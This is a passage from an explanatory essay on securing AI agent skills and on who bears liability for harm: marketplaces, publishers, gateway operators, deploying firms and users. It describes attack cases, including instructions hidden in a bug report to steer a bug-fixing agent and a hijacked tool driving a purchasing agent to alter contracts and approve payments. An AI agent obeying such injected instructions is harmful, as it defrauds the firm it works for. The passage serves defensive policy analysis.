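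This argument works best when harm builds up over time, as when a thief runs up charges on a stolen model key, and is much weaker when the damage is immediate. Attackers exported Cloudflare's support cases in about three minutes, so a one-day recovery would not have kept the text private. A firm should therefore be more willing to centralise agents whose mistakes it can reverse than agents that send payments or handle secrets.

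A firm can also centralise some powers but not others. The six agencies recommend both separating agents and checking each request at a "centralised policy decision point". These recommendations are compatible if the central service only approves or refuses requests and holds no credentials for mail or payments. An attacker who took over the service could approve harmful requests, but would still need an agent to make them. If the service broke down, agents that required its approval would have to stop.

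Withdrawing installed skills involves a similar choice. A central service that can only disable skills is a single point of failure, since an attacker who took it over could cause an outage. If the service can also install replacements, the attacker could use it to send malware to every machine, which makes it a single point of exposure as well.

### Who answers for the harm

The publisher of a deliberately malicious skill is most to blame, but victims may never find out who it was. The others' responsibility depends largely on what each could have controlled. For example, an honest publisher whose account is stolen could have protected the account better and pinned the packages the skill uses. Li and colleagues also want skill authors to list the files and network connections a skill needs, so users know what they are accepting.

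A marketplace can't guarantee that every skill is safe, but it controls how it labels skills and responds to reports. Li and colleagues argue that marketplaces should explain what a review covered, because calling a scanned skill "vetted" implies more than a scan can establish. A marketplace that leaves a skill online for weeks after a credible report bears more responsibility than one that removes it the same day.

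Gateway operators and tool hosts choose which credentials to store and what each one can access. Smithery's customers could not control whether its build machine held a key to every server. Customers who connect accounts with more permissions than a task needs make the damage from a breach worse, but they do not cause the breach.

Users' consent is a weak reason to blame them. Eykholt and colleagues tested a bug-fixing agent whose developers argued that anyone who tagged a bug report for the agent had agreed to everything it then did. But a person looking at the testers' bug report could not see all the instructions in it, and a user can't meaningfully agree to instructions an attacker has hidden. Companies that choose agents for their staff have more responsibility, because they can review skills, restrict permissions and keep a list of what is installed.

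*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides the practical duties among three groups. Developers should limit permissions to the current task, companies that deploy agents should decide when further permission is necessary, and cloud platforms should provide isolated environments. It leaves out marketplaces and does not settle who should pay for a loss. The six agencies tell organisations to define legal accountability and risk ownership in their policies, but a firm can't use an internal policy to determine what its suppliers owe it.

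Proving what happened can be difficult too. In another of the agencies' hypothetical cases, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out each action. *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (Crowell, 2026) advises companies to keep records of how they reduced such risks. For the purchasing agent, these would include who approved its access, what each credential allowed and when the company cancelled it.
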